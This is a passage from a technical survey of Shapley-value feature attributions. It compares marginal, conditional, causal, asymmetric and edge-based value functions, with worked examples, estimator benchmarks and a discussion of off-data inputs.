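In the reported experiments, the marginal attributions were closer to the true ones than the conditional attributions were. But the "true" attribution of feature $j$ was $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient, which is exactly the marginal formula for a linear model. The marginal method could therefore be wrong only through sampling error. It did best on features with zero coefficients, because replacing them never changes the output and so causes no sampling error. The conditional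 method was bound to look wrong for correlated features, even with perfect estimates. Both methods' attributions add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, so the total doesn't favor either one. The experiments show how much the two definitions differ, but can't establish which is right.

### Changing a real feature

The case for the marginal expectation therefore depends on its premises. It is hard to deny that inputs are distinct from real features, since an auditor can type anything into the fields. The premise that overwriting one input leaves the others unchanged depends on where the program begins. If the software calculates a debt-to-income ratio from the income field, changing the income also changes the ratio, and the premise holds only if the analyst treats the ratio as an input of its own.

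The more controversial premise is that the question concerns only the program. Suppose a rejected applicant learns from an attribution that education lowered the score by ten points. The applicant may want to know what would happen if they got a degree. A degree may also lead to a different occupation and a higher income, but overwriting the education field leaves those inputs unchanged.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate. The debate is about whether a feature should get credit if the model never uses it directly. One reason to give it credit is redlining, in which lenders excluded people by race by refusing loans in certain neighborhoods. A model can do the same without using race as an input.

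Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal attributions ignore root causes, such as genes, that act mainly through other features. They drop the distinction between inputs and real features and use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

where the intervention now acts on the real features. Setting one feature can therefore change the distribution of any feature that it affects.

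A two-feature chain shows the difference. Suppose $X_1$ measures how summery the season is and $X_2$ is the temperature, both centered to have mean zero. The season affects the temperature through $X_2 = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise also has mean zero. The model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. We want to explain the prediction for the input $(1, 1)$.

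| Features kept | Marginal expectation | Causal value function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only when the season alone is kept. Overwriting the season field doesn't affect the temperature field, so the average output stays at 0. Changing the actual season raises both the average temperature and the average output to 1. The marginal attributions are 0 for season and 1 for temperature. With the causal value function, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

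### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Take an order in which the features in $P$ come before feature $i$ and those in $R$ come after it. The direct effect is the change from putting $x_i$ into the model while the features in $R$ keep their current distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_P = x_P)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_P, X_i, X_R) \mid do(X_P = x_P)]$$

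The indirect effect is the further change that comes from $x_i$ shifting the distribution of the features in $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_P = x_P, X_i = x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) \mid do(X_P = x_P)]$$

Averaging each part over all orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. In the bike example, the season's 1/2 is entirely indirect and the temperature's 1/2 is entirely direct. Marginal attributions never include an indirect effect, because the features in $R$ always keep the same distribution.

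Conditional expectations also give 1/2 each here, but for a different reason. A summery season is evidence of warm weather whether or not it causes it. To separate evidence from causation, Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce the same distribution of features. With the model $f = x_2$, the input (1, 1) and an average of 1 for $X_2$ when $X_1 = 1$, the attributions to $X_1$ and $X_2$ are:

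| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A common cause affects both | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The last column shows a method by Frye and colleagues, described below. Neither the marginal nor the conditional attributions change from row to row, because neither method uses the causal structure. Causal attributions give $X_1$ credit only when it affects $X_2$. If all the correlations come from a common cause, causal attributions match marginal ones for any model.

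Heskes and colleagues also tried the method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13 °C and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal attributions were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. The causal attributions also gave credit to the season, and so distinguished a cool day for October from a warm day for December. Heskes and colleagues appeal to Norm Theory, as Merrick and Taly did, to argue that people judge a temperature against what is normal for the time of year.

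To use the method, the user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from common causes or from mutual influence. A complete causal graph isn't needed. For the bike data, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. The attributions depend on these choices, which the data can't confirm because all four structures in the table fit the same data.

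### Putting causes before effects

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige use causal knowledge to restrict the average to orders in which known causes come before their effects. They use conditional expectations as the value function. This gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. In the bike example, the season must come first, so it gets 1 and the temperature gets 0.

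They applied this to the Adult census data, with age, sex, race and native country placed before the other eight features. Their attributions divide the model's accuracy across the whole data set rather than a single prediction. Sex got a fairly small share with ordinary Shapley values but the largest share with asymmetric ones, worth about 3% of accuracy. Sex added little once marital status, occupation and working hours were known, but it predicted income well on its own, partly because it helps predict those features.

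Reversing the order changes what the attribution measures. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which men were admitted more often, 62% to 38%, only because more women applied to the competitive department. In a second simulation, men at the college also recommended other men, which the data didn't record, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The researchers put department before gender, so gender got credit only for what the choice of department couldn't explain. Gender's attribution was zero in the first simulation and clearly above zero in the second, although the admission rates were almost the same. This ordering works only if the analyst is right that choice of department is a fair reason for the gap.

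Asymmetric values can be sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4 under both the asymmetric and causal methods. If the analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric attributions jump to 0 and 1/2, while the causal ones stay at 1/4. They still see a case for the asymmetric version when events have a clear order in time, because people tend to credit the root cause.

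### Contributions to real outcomes

Jung and colleagues extend the causal approach from a model's output to outcomes in the world. In their example, a video streaming company wants to know how much discounts, bugs and sales calls each contribute to keeping customers. No program computes this outcome, so the company can't change the inputs and rerun it. Jung and colleagues define do-Shapley values using $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where $Y$ is the real outcome. If $Y$ is instead a model's output, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values.

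Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley is the only measure with the following four properties. The attributions add up to the total effect, a feature with no causal effect gets zero, features with equal causal effects get equal credit, and the attributions of any set of features add up to approximately the effect of setting those features. These properties refer to interventions, so the theorem supports do-Shapley only for readers who already want a causal measure.

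The main difficulty is estimating the effects of interventions that nobody has carried out. Hidden common causes can make this impossible, and $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions to check. Jung and colleagues give a graphical condition that guarantees all the effects can be estimated and is much faster to check than every coalition. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the work to one check per feature. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, train a single causal model that can estimate all the effects without deriving a formula for each one.

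In simulations with three causal structures, the feature rankings from Jung and colleagues' best estimator had correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true do-Shapley rankings. For conditional Shapley values, the correlations were −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. But this comparison uses do-Shapley as the standard, so it has the same weakness as the one by Janzing and colleagues.

### Intervening on arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, argue that causal Shapley values give too much credit to features in the middle of a chain. Setting the temperature to 1, for example, credits it with warmth that came from the season. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal graph as the players. Intervening on an arrow fixes the value that one feature passes to another, or to the model, and leaves the other arrows unchanged.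 Arrows into a feature must be added before arrows out of it, and each feature's credit is the sum of the credit given to its outgoing arrows.

In the bike example, fixing the arrow from season to temperature raises the average output from 0 to 1. Fixing the arrow from temperature to the model then adds nothing. The season therefore gets 1 and the temperature gets 0, the same as with asymmetric values. This makes sense if we want to know what each feature added of its own, because the noise in this input is zero, so the temperature is exactly the value expected for the season.

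The two methods can differ when the model also uses the season directly. Asymmetric values always add the season first, so the season gets no credit for effects that appear only after the temperature is set. DAG-SHAP can add the arrow from season to model after the one from temperature to model, so the season can get some of that credit.

DAG-SHAP had the smallest error in all six of the main comparisons, which covered three data sets and two types of model. On simulated data with a neural network, its average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal attributions and 58.75 for causal ones. To get the correct answers for measuring these errors, Sun and colleagues split features into separate copies for their arrows and computed asymmetric causal values for the copies. Intervening on a copy is then the same as intervening on an arrow, so this benchmark also assumes the definition it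 is meant to test.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the marginal expectation can accept all these examples and reply that they concern a different question. Frye and colleagues themselves say that Janzing and colleagues treat the prediction process as the causal process, while asymmetric values deal with causes in the data. Janzing and Blöbaum, who both worked on the original argument, also helped develop do-Shapley, and the do-Shapley paper states that the marginal version matches it only if the features don't affect each other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) likewise describes marginal attributions as a special case of interventional ones.

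One practical argument for marginal attributions is that they need no causal graph. The causal method can give different explanations for the same program and data, depending on causal facts that neither contains. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to supply these facts by learning the graph from the data, but errors in the graph lead to errors in the explanation, and Frye and colleagues warn that graph-learning methods vary widely in performance.

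Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, defends the marginal expectation by criticizing the conditional one. With two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of two asymmetric explanations, one where $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and one where $X_2$ causes $X_1$. In the bike example, these explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (1/2, 1/2). Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. The marginal approach has problems with unrealistic inputs, but Rozenfeld considers these practical and at least partly fixable.

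The arithmetic is correct, but it follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over both orders. The conclusion holds only if the reader interprets the attributions causally. Someone who wants to know how much knowing a feature's value helps predict the output is not making a causal claim. The criticism also doesn't apply to causal Shapley values, since Rozenfeld explicitly exempts methods that use a known causal structure and welcomes attempts to add one.

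The choice therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Marginal attributions describe how the output changes when someone overwrites the program's inputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider the natural question for debugging. Causal attributions describe how the output changes when the real features change and affect each other. Suppose the moving company's model hires every good lifter and ignores gender. With the applicant shares from the earlier example, the marginal attributions for a hired man are 0 for gender and 0.5 for lifting. If gender affects lifting ability and nothing else links the two, the causal attributions are 0.028 for gender and 0.472 for lifting.

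*Null importance* (2026) stresses that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the value function. Here, a zero attribution under the marginal expectation means only that the program doesn't use the gender field.

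## Conditional expectations and correlated features

As the hiring models showed, conditional expectations can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, because that feature's value reveals something about the other features. Critics call this a defect, but it may also help an auditor detect when a model depends on race or gender through other features.

### How an unused feature gets credit

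Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both features have a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is $\rho$. For such features, the average of $X_1$ given $X_2 = x_2$ is $\rho x_2$. If the explained input is (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

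| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional | Conditional, $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | $\rho$ | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when feature 2 is kept alone. With a correlation of 0.8, a value of 1 for feature 2 suggests that feature 1 is also above average, so the expected output rises to 0.8. If feature 2 joins first, it therefore gets 0.8 and feature 1 gets the remaining 0.2. If feature 1 joins first, it gets 1 and feature 2 gets nothing, because the output is already certain. The averages over the two orders are

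$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1 - \rho)\right] = 1 - \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho + 0\right] = \frac{\rho}{2}$$

For $\rho = 0.8$, these are 0.6 and 0.4, while the marginal attributions are 1 and 0. With perfect correlation, each feature gets 1/2.

The unused feature can get credit even when there is nothing to explain. At (0, 1) the output is 0, which is also its average. Feature 2 still gets $\rho/2$, because its high value led us to expect a high output, and feature 1 gets $-\rho/2$ for disappointing that expectation. (Gevaert and Saeys give $-\rho/2$ as the attribution of feature 2, but by their own definition this is the attribution of feature 1.)

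When the model uses both features, correlation moves their attributions closer together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) simulates the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with standard normal features. At the input (1, 1, 1), the attributions are 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If features 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$, the same calculation as above gives them $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. With a correlation of 0.8, they get 2.4 and 2.6, even though feature 3's coefficient is 50% larger than feature 2's.

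None of this violates Shapley's axioms, which apply to the value function $v$, not the model $f$. In the first example, adding feature 2 to the empty coalition changes $v$ from 0 to 0.8, so the Dummy axiom doesn't require its attribution to be zero.

### Matching records and unique values

Sundararajan and Najmi study conditional expectations computed directly from a data set. For each coalition of kept features, the analyst averages the model's output over the records that match the explained input exactly on those features.

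Suppose no other record shares any of the explained input's feature values. Any single feature then identifies the record, so every non-empty coalition has value $f(x)$. Whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average output. Each of the $n$ features joins first in an equal share of the orderings, so they all get the same attribution, regardless of how the model uses them.

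In the diabetes model, body mass index has a coefficient of 399 and sex has a coefficient of 0. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make every value unique, and the two features would then get identical attributions for every patient. This is a realistic problem because continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly.

This is a strong objection to exact matching, but it doesn't count against the conditional expectation itself. If $f = x_1$ again but the features are independent, the true conditional attributions at (1, 1) are 1 and 0. Exact matching gives about 1/2 each, and more data doesn't help, because the values of a continuous feature still don't repeat.

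An obvious remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting two values as equal if they differed by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. They found that the two thresholds gave different attributions and saw no clear way to choose between them.

### The squared-feature example and linearity

Their next example has a rare record, (5, 5), with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The records (1, 1) and (1, 2) share the remaining probability equally. The model is $x_2^2$, so it ignores feature 1. Its output for the rare record is 25, and its average output is about 2.5 when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. A value of 5 in either feature identifies the rare record, so each feature, including the unused one, gets half of the 22.5 difference, or 11.25.

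If these probabilities describe the real population, then $x_1 = 5$ implies $x_2 = 5$, and 11.25 correctly measures what feature 1 reveals. If the rare record is one unusual person in a data set, the link between the two values may be a coincidence. The calculation is the same in both cases. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses a feature it was supposed to ignore.

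They also use this example to argue that conditional attributions violate linearity, which requires a feature's attribution in a sum of models to equal the sum of its attributions in each model. They add the model $x_1$ to $x_2^2$ and compute the attribution of feature 2. They treat feature 2 as the only feature of $x_2^2$, so it gets the full 22.5 there, and feature 1 as the only feature of $x_1$, so feature 2 gets nothing. In the combined model they count both features, and feature 2 gets $(30 - 3.5)/2 = 13.25$ instead of the 22.5 that linearity requires.

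This comparison changes the set of features along with the model. If both features count throughout, the attributions do add up:

| Model | Output at (5, 5) | Average output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2^2$ | 25 | 2.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| $x_1$ | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2^2 + x_1$ | 30 | 3.5 | 13.25 | 13.25 |

The conditional attributions for a sum of models must equal the sum of the attributions for each model, because the conditional expectation is linear in the model $f$ and the Shapley value is linear in the value function $v$. Gevaert and Saeys likewise list the conditional method among the linear ones. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity for a pair of small decision trees trained on the diabetes data, but exact conditional attributions could not produce such failures when both trees use the same ten features and the same distribution. The squared-feature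 example shows that the attributions depend on which features the analyst counts, not that linearity fails.

Their objection about monotonicity is stronger. Take the model $100x_1 + x_2$ and three equally likely records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising feature 2 always raises the output, yet its conditional attribution falls from 16.1 at (1, 0) to −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because feature 2 is 0 only when feature 1 is 1, so a 0 guarantees a high output, while a 1 can occur with a low output. The marginal attributions rise with the feature, from −0.67 at (1, 0) to 0.33 at (1, 1). Someone who saw only the conditional attributions could easily conclude that raising feature 2 lowers the model's output.

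All these anomalies come from dependence between the features. When features are independent, the conditional and marginal expectations are equal, so the irrelevant-feature property and monotonicity hold again. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a suitable distribution brings the conditional attributions arbitrarily close to Baseline Shapley. For example, each feature can independently take its baseline value almost always and its value in the explained input very rarely.

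### Duplicated features

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, gives another example of how attributions depend on the feature set. A data set has two features, $A$ and $B$, and someone adds a third, $C$, that always equals $B$. Once $B$ or $C$ is in the coalition, the other adds no information. Write $\Delta(i, S)$ for the amount that feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. With all three features, the conditional attributions are

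$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A, \varnothing) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A, B), \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(B, \varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{6}\Delta(B, A)$$

Without $C$, the weights for $A$ and $B$ are all 1/2. Adding the duplicate $C$ changes $A$'s attribution because $A$ joins after at least one copy of $B$ in two thirds of the orders instead of half.

For a concrete case, let the model be the product of $A$ and $B$, let each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and explain the output when both are 1. There are 0.75 points to divide:

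| Method | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, without $C$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| Conditional, with $C$ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Marginal, model uses $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Marginal, model uses the average of $B$ and $C$ | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

Adding the duplicate cuts the conditional attribution of $B$ by more than half, and the combined share of $B$ and $C$ falls from 0.375 to 0.333. Kumar and colleagues note that if $B$ is a sensitive attribute and $C$ an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different numbers.

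They suggest that asymmetric Shapley values avoid the problem if $C$ is known to be an effect of $B$. The duplicate, $C$, would then get zero and leave the other attributions unchanged. $C$ does get zero, but the other attributions change if all the allowed orders have equal weight. $B$ must come before $C$, which leaves the orders $ABC$, $BAC$ and $BCA$. $A$ comes after $B$ in two of the three, so it still gets 0.417, and $B$ gets 0.333.

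The marginal attributions have a different weakness in this example. They differ between a model that uses $B$ and one that uses the average of $B$ and $C$, even though both models give the same output for every real record. The conditional attributions are the same for both models, because the conditional expectation averages only over inputs that occur in the data.

### Realistic inputs and hidden proxies

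One of the main reasons to prefer conditional expectations is that they avoid impossible inputs. Suppose a model uses body mass index and the coalition keeps only a person's weight. As Chen and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey, the conditional method then considers only body mass index values that are plausible for that weight. The marginal method would also pair a very heavy person's weight with a very thin person's body mass index.

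Supporters also think it is useful to give unused features credit. Kumar and colleagues connect this with an idea from Adler and colleagues (2018), who measure how much information a feature carries by trying to predict it from the remaining features. If the other features in a loan model nearly determine an applicant's race, deleting the race column removes little information. An attribution that gives race no credit would then miss something important about the model's decisions.

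Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict whether people would die within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, which is closely related to waist circumference. The marginal method gave body mass index no credit. When they included it as a fifth feature in the conditional calculation, it got a substantial share of the credit and the other features' shares shrank.

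An auditor could do the same with an excluded attribute such as race, if the data include it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies. Those tools may even give clearer results. In the first example, knowing feature 2 raises the expected output by 0.8, but its attribution is only 0.4 because it shares the credit with feature 1. If ten features always had the same value, each would get a tenth of the credit. A small conditional attribution for race could therefore mean either that race is nearly irrelevant or that a dozen other features carry the same information.

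A large attribution also doesn't show why the attribute helps predict the output. A lender might have chosen postcodes to stand in for race, or the model might use income for legitimate reasons in a population where income differs by race. The conditional attribution can be the same in both cases. It can alert an auditor to a possible proxy, but the auditor still needs to find out which features carry the information and whether using them is acceptable. The causal methods in the previous section address part of this problem, but they require assumptions about what causes what.

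### Estimating the conditional expectation

Conditional attributions require estimating an average for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, and exact matching on the kept features rarely works. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sorts the estimation methods into six classes. One class assumes that the kept features are independent of the missing ones, which produces the marginal attributions. The study calls these estimates biased when features are dependent, which is true if the target is the conditional expectation.

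The simplest way to model dependence is to assume that the features have a joint normal distribution. If $\mu$ contains their means and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances, the average of the missing features is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1} (x_S - \mu_S)$$

For a linear model, one can insert these averages and run the model once. For other models, one draws many replacement values from the conditional distribution and averages the model's outputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) also use a Gaussian copula, which lets each feature keep its own distribution and assumes normality only in how the features depend on each other.

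Both approaches can miss a relationship that isn't roughly monotonic. Suppose $X_1$ is standard normal, $X_2$ is always its square, and the model is $f = x_2$. At (2, 4), either feature determines the output, so each should get 1.5, half the difference between the output of 4 and the average output of 1. But the correlation between the features is zero, because large positive and large negative values of $X_1$ both go with large values of $X_2$. Assuming normality therefore gives 0 to feature 1 and 3 to feature 2, as if the features were independent. A copula has the same problem.

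Aas, Jullum and Løland also offer a kernel method, a gradual version of near matching that weights each record by how closely it resembles the explained input on the kept features. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it needs a measure of similarity, and when the coalition is large there may be no similar records. In the 2022 survey's example, accepting anyone within 0.025 feet of a height of 5.879 feet finds more people than an exact match would, but far fewer of them will also match on ten other features.

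More flexible methods learn the relationships from the data. Frye and colleagues, in a separate paper from the one on asymmetric values, train a generative model that produces realistic stand-ins for any set of missing features. They also propose a surrogate, a single model that takes the kept features, together with markers for the missing ones, and predicts the original model's output directly. This works because the prediction that minimizes the average squared error is the conditional expectation:

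$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ (f(X) - c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S \right]$$

One can also train a separate regression for every coalition. This resembles the Ljubljana group's early approach, but the regressions predict the output of the model being explained rather than the true outcomes, so they still describe that model.

When a tree splits on a missing feature, the SHAP package's older method for decision trees takes a shortcut by following both branches and weighting them by the number of training records that went each way. Kumar and colleagues point out that this method cannot give credit to a feature that appears in none of the trees, since the trees hold no information about its distribution. So an auditor couldn't use it to look for proxies of an excluded attribute, even though researchers often classify it as conditional.

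### How much the estimator matters

All these methods estimate the same quantity but can give very different results. For $f = x_1$ at (1, 1) with a correlation of 0.8, the correct conditional attributions are 0.6 and 0.4. Assuming independence gives 1 and 0, and exact matching gives 0.5 and 0.5.

Nobody knows the correct attributions on real data, so Frye and colleagues proposed measuring the squared difference between each estimated coalition value and the model's actual output, averaged over coalitions and inputs. Even a perfect estimate has some error, because the features in a coalition usually don't fully determine the output. But this unavoidable error is the same for every method, so the measure can still be used to compare them.

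Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used this measure to compare a wide range of methods with TabPFN. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial data sets. Given a new table of data, it makes predictions without further training, so it can serve as a separate regression for every coalition at little cost. Some of their results were (lower is better):

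| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Generative neural network | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Random forest for each coalition | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN for each coalition | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |

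The abalone dataset of shellfish measurements shows the largest gap between the independence method and the others. Its seven features have an average correlation of 0.89, so the marginal and conditional expectations differ greatly. This gap doesn't mean that marginal attributions are wrong, because the test scores methods on how well they predict the output from the kept features, which the conditional expectation does by definition.

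No estimator was best in every case. TabPFN did best on the abalone and diabetes data, where the models being explained were smooth. On the wine data, where the model was a random forest, TabPFN's error was about twice that of separate random forests and almost as high as when the features were assumed to be independent. Olsen and Christensen conclude, in line with earlier work, that the estimator should resemble the model it helps to explain. In simulations with normally distributed features, the methods that assume normality did best, but they did notably worse when the features followed a different distribution.

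TabPFN can also handle missing values itself, but giving it the full data set once and marking features as missing produced poor estimates, with errors between about 5 and 6.5 on the abalone data for the newer versions. This is probably because its training included few tables in which whole columns were missing. A model that accepts missing values therefore does not necessarily output the conditional expectation.

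Software now makes it fairly easy to try several estimators. The package described in *shapr* (2025) offers many in R and Python, including the independence method. If the attributions change a lot between reasonable estimators, the analyst should report that.

### What each method preserves

Functional decomposition gives a precise account of how the two expectations differ. The idea is to write the model as a sum of components, one for each set of features. Gevaert and Saeys define the component for a set $S$ as the value of the coalition minus everything its smaller subsets already account for:

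$$g_S(x) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} g_T(x)$$

The Shapley value divides each component equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{g_S(x)}{|S|}$$

For $f = x_1$ with correlated normal features, the marginal expectation gives $g_1 = x_1$ and sets the other components to zero, which is the model itself. The conditional expectation gives

$$g_1 = x_1, \qquad g_2 = \rho x_2, \qquad g_{12} = -\rho x_2$$

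The last component looks like an interaction, although the model has none. It appears because the first two components both count the information that the two features share. Feature 2 gets all of $g_2$ and half of $g_{12}$, for a total of $\rho x_2 / 2$, as before.

Gevaert and Saeys call a decomposition minimal if it introduces no unnecessary components. The marginal decomposition is minimal, but the conditional one is not. They prove that a linear decomposition is minimal exactly when removing a feature the model ignores never changes the result. Minimality also guarantees that if a feature enters the model only through a term of its own, its Shapley attribution depends only on its own value. Conditional attributions lack this property. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, feature 1 gets $x_1 + \rho(x_1 - x_2)/2$, so its attribution changes with feature 2.

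Two features with the same value and the same role in the model always get equal marginal attributions if swapping them also leaves the distribution unchanged. Gevaert and Saeys state that it is enough for all features to have the same individual distribution. That is true when each replacement value is drawn separately, but not when they all come from one record. For example, if the features are standard normal and only features 1 and 3 are correlated, at 0.8, then the marginal attributions of features 1 and 2 for $f = (x_1 + x_2)x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) are 0.1 and 0.5.

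| Property | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output | Yes | Yes |
| Attributions for a sum of models add up, with the features and distribution fixed | Yes | Yes |
| A feature the model ignores gets zero | Yes | No |
| The attribution of a feature with its own separate term depends only on its own value | Yes | No |
| If the output never falls as a feature rises, neither does its attribution | Yes | No |
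| Features with the same role and value get equal attributions | If the distribution treats them alike | If the distribution treats them alike |
| Models that agree on every input in the data get the same attributions | No | Yes |

An attribution method whose attributions sum to the difference from the average cannot have both the third property and the last. Suppose two features always have equal values in the data, and one model returns the first feature while another returns the second. The models agree on every real input, so the last property requires the same attributions for both. But the third property requires all the credit to go to the first feature in one model and to the second in the other.

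## Off-data inputs and extrapolation

The main weakness of baseline and marginal methods is that they run the model on inputs that may never occur. Every coalition combines some values from the explained input with others from a reference. When features are correlated, many of these combinations are rare in the data. The training data contained few or no such off-data inputs, so the model's output on them may be meaningless, yet it counts toward the attributions like any other output.

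A large share of the inputs used in the calculation can be off-data. Suppose two features have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. If an analyst pairs one person's value of the first feature with a random person's value of the second, about 35% of the pairs fall outside the region that holds 99% of the real data.

### Four models that agree on all the data

Suppose the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half the time. The four models below all return 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so no test on real data can tell them apart. They differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The last two columns give the attributions of features 1 and 2 at (1, 1):

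| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1 + 10x_1(1 - x_2)$ | 11 | 0 | 3, −2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the fourth model, keeping only feature 1 gives a value of 6, the average of 11 and 1. Keeping only feature 2 gives 0.5, and so does keeping neither. Feature 1 therefore adds 5.5 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 3. Feature 2 adds 0 if it comes first and −5 if second, an average of −2.5.

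For any model that returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), the marginal attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{f(1,0) - f(0,1)}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{f(1,0) - f(0,1)}{4}$$

The data determine only the sum, 0.5. How the two features divide it depends entirely on outputs for inputs that never occur.

One interpretation is that the marginal method is working correctly, because the four models are different functions and its attributions reflect that. Suppose the features are readings from two sensors that have always agreed. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 while the first still reads 1, the first model still returns 1 but the fourth returns 11. An engineer would want to know this in advance, and the conditional attributions do not show it.

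The other reading is that the marginal method reports behavior that never matters. If (1, 0) is impossible, as when one feature is a copy of the other, the four models will always give the same output for any given person. Someone who receives an ordinary output of 1 is then told that feature 2 lowered it by 2.5, because of an input that nobody could have. This reading is more convincing if the missing combinations are impossible than if they just haven't happened yet, and it's often impossible to tell which is true from the data alone.

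*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, illustrates the objection with impossible inputs. A data set has two independent standard normal features, and an engineer adds a third, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. To value the coalition of the first two features, the marginal method keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draws $x_3$ at random, which almost always breaks the equation. The model never saw such an input in training, so its output there is a poor guide to a real prediction. Two models that agree on every possible input can therefore get different attributions. At (1, 1, 1), for instance, a model that outputs $x_3$ gets 0, 0 and 1, while one that computes $x_1 x_2$ from the first two features gets 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

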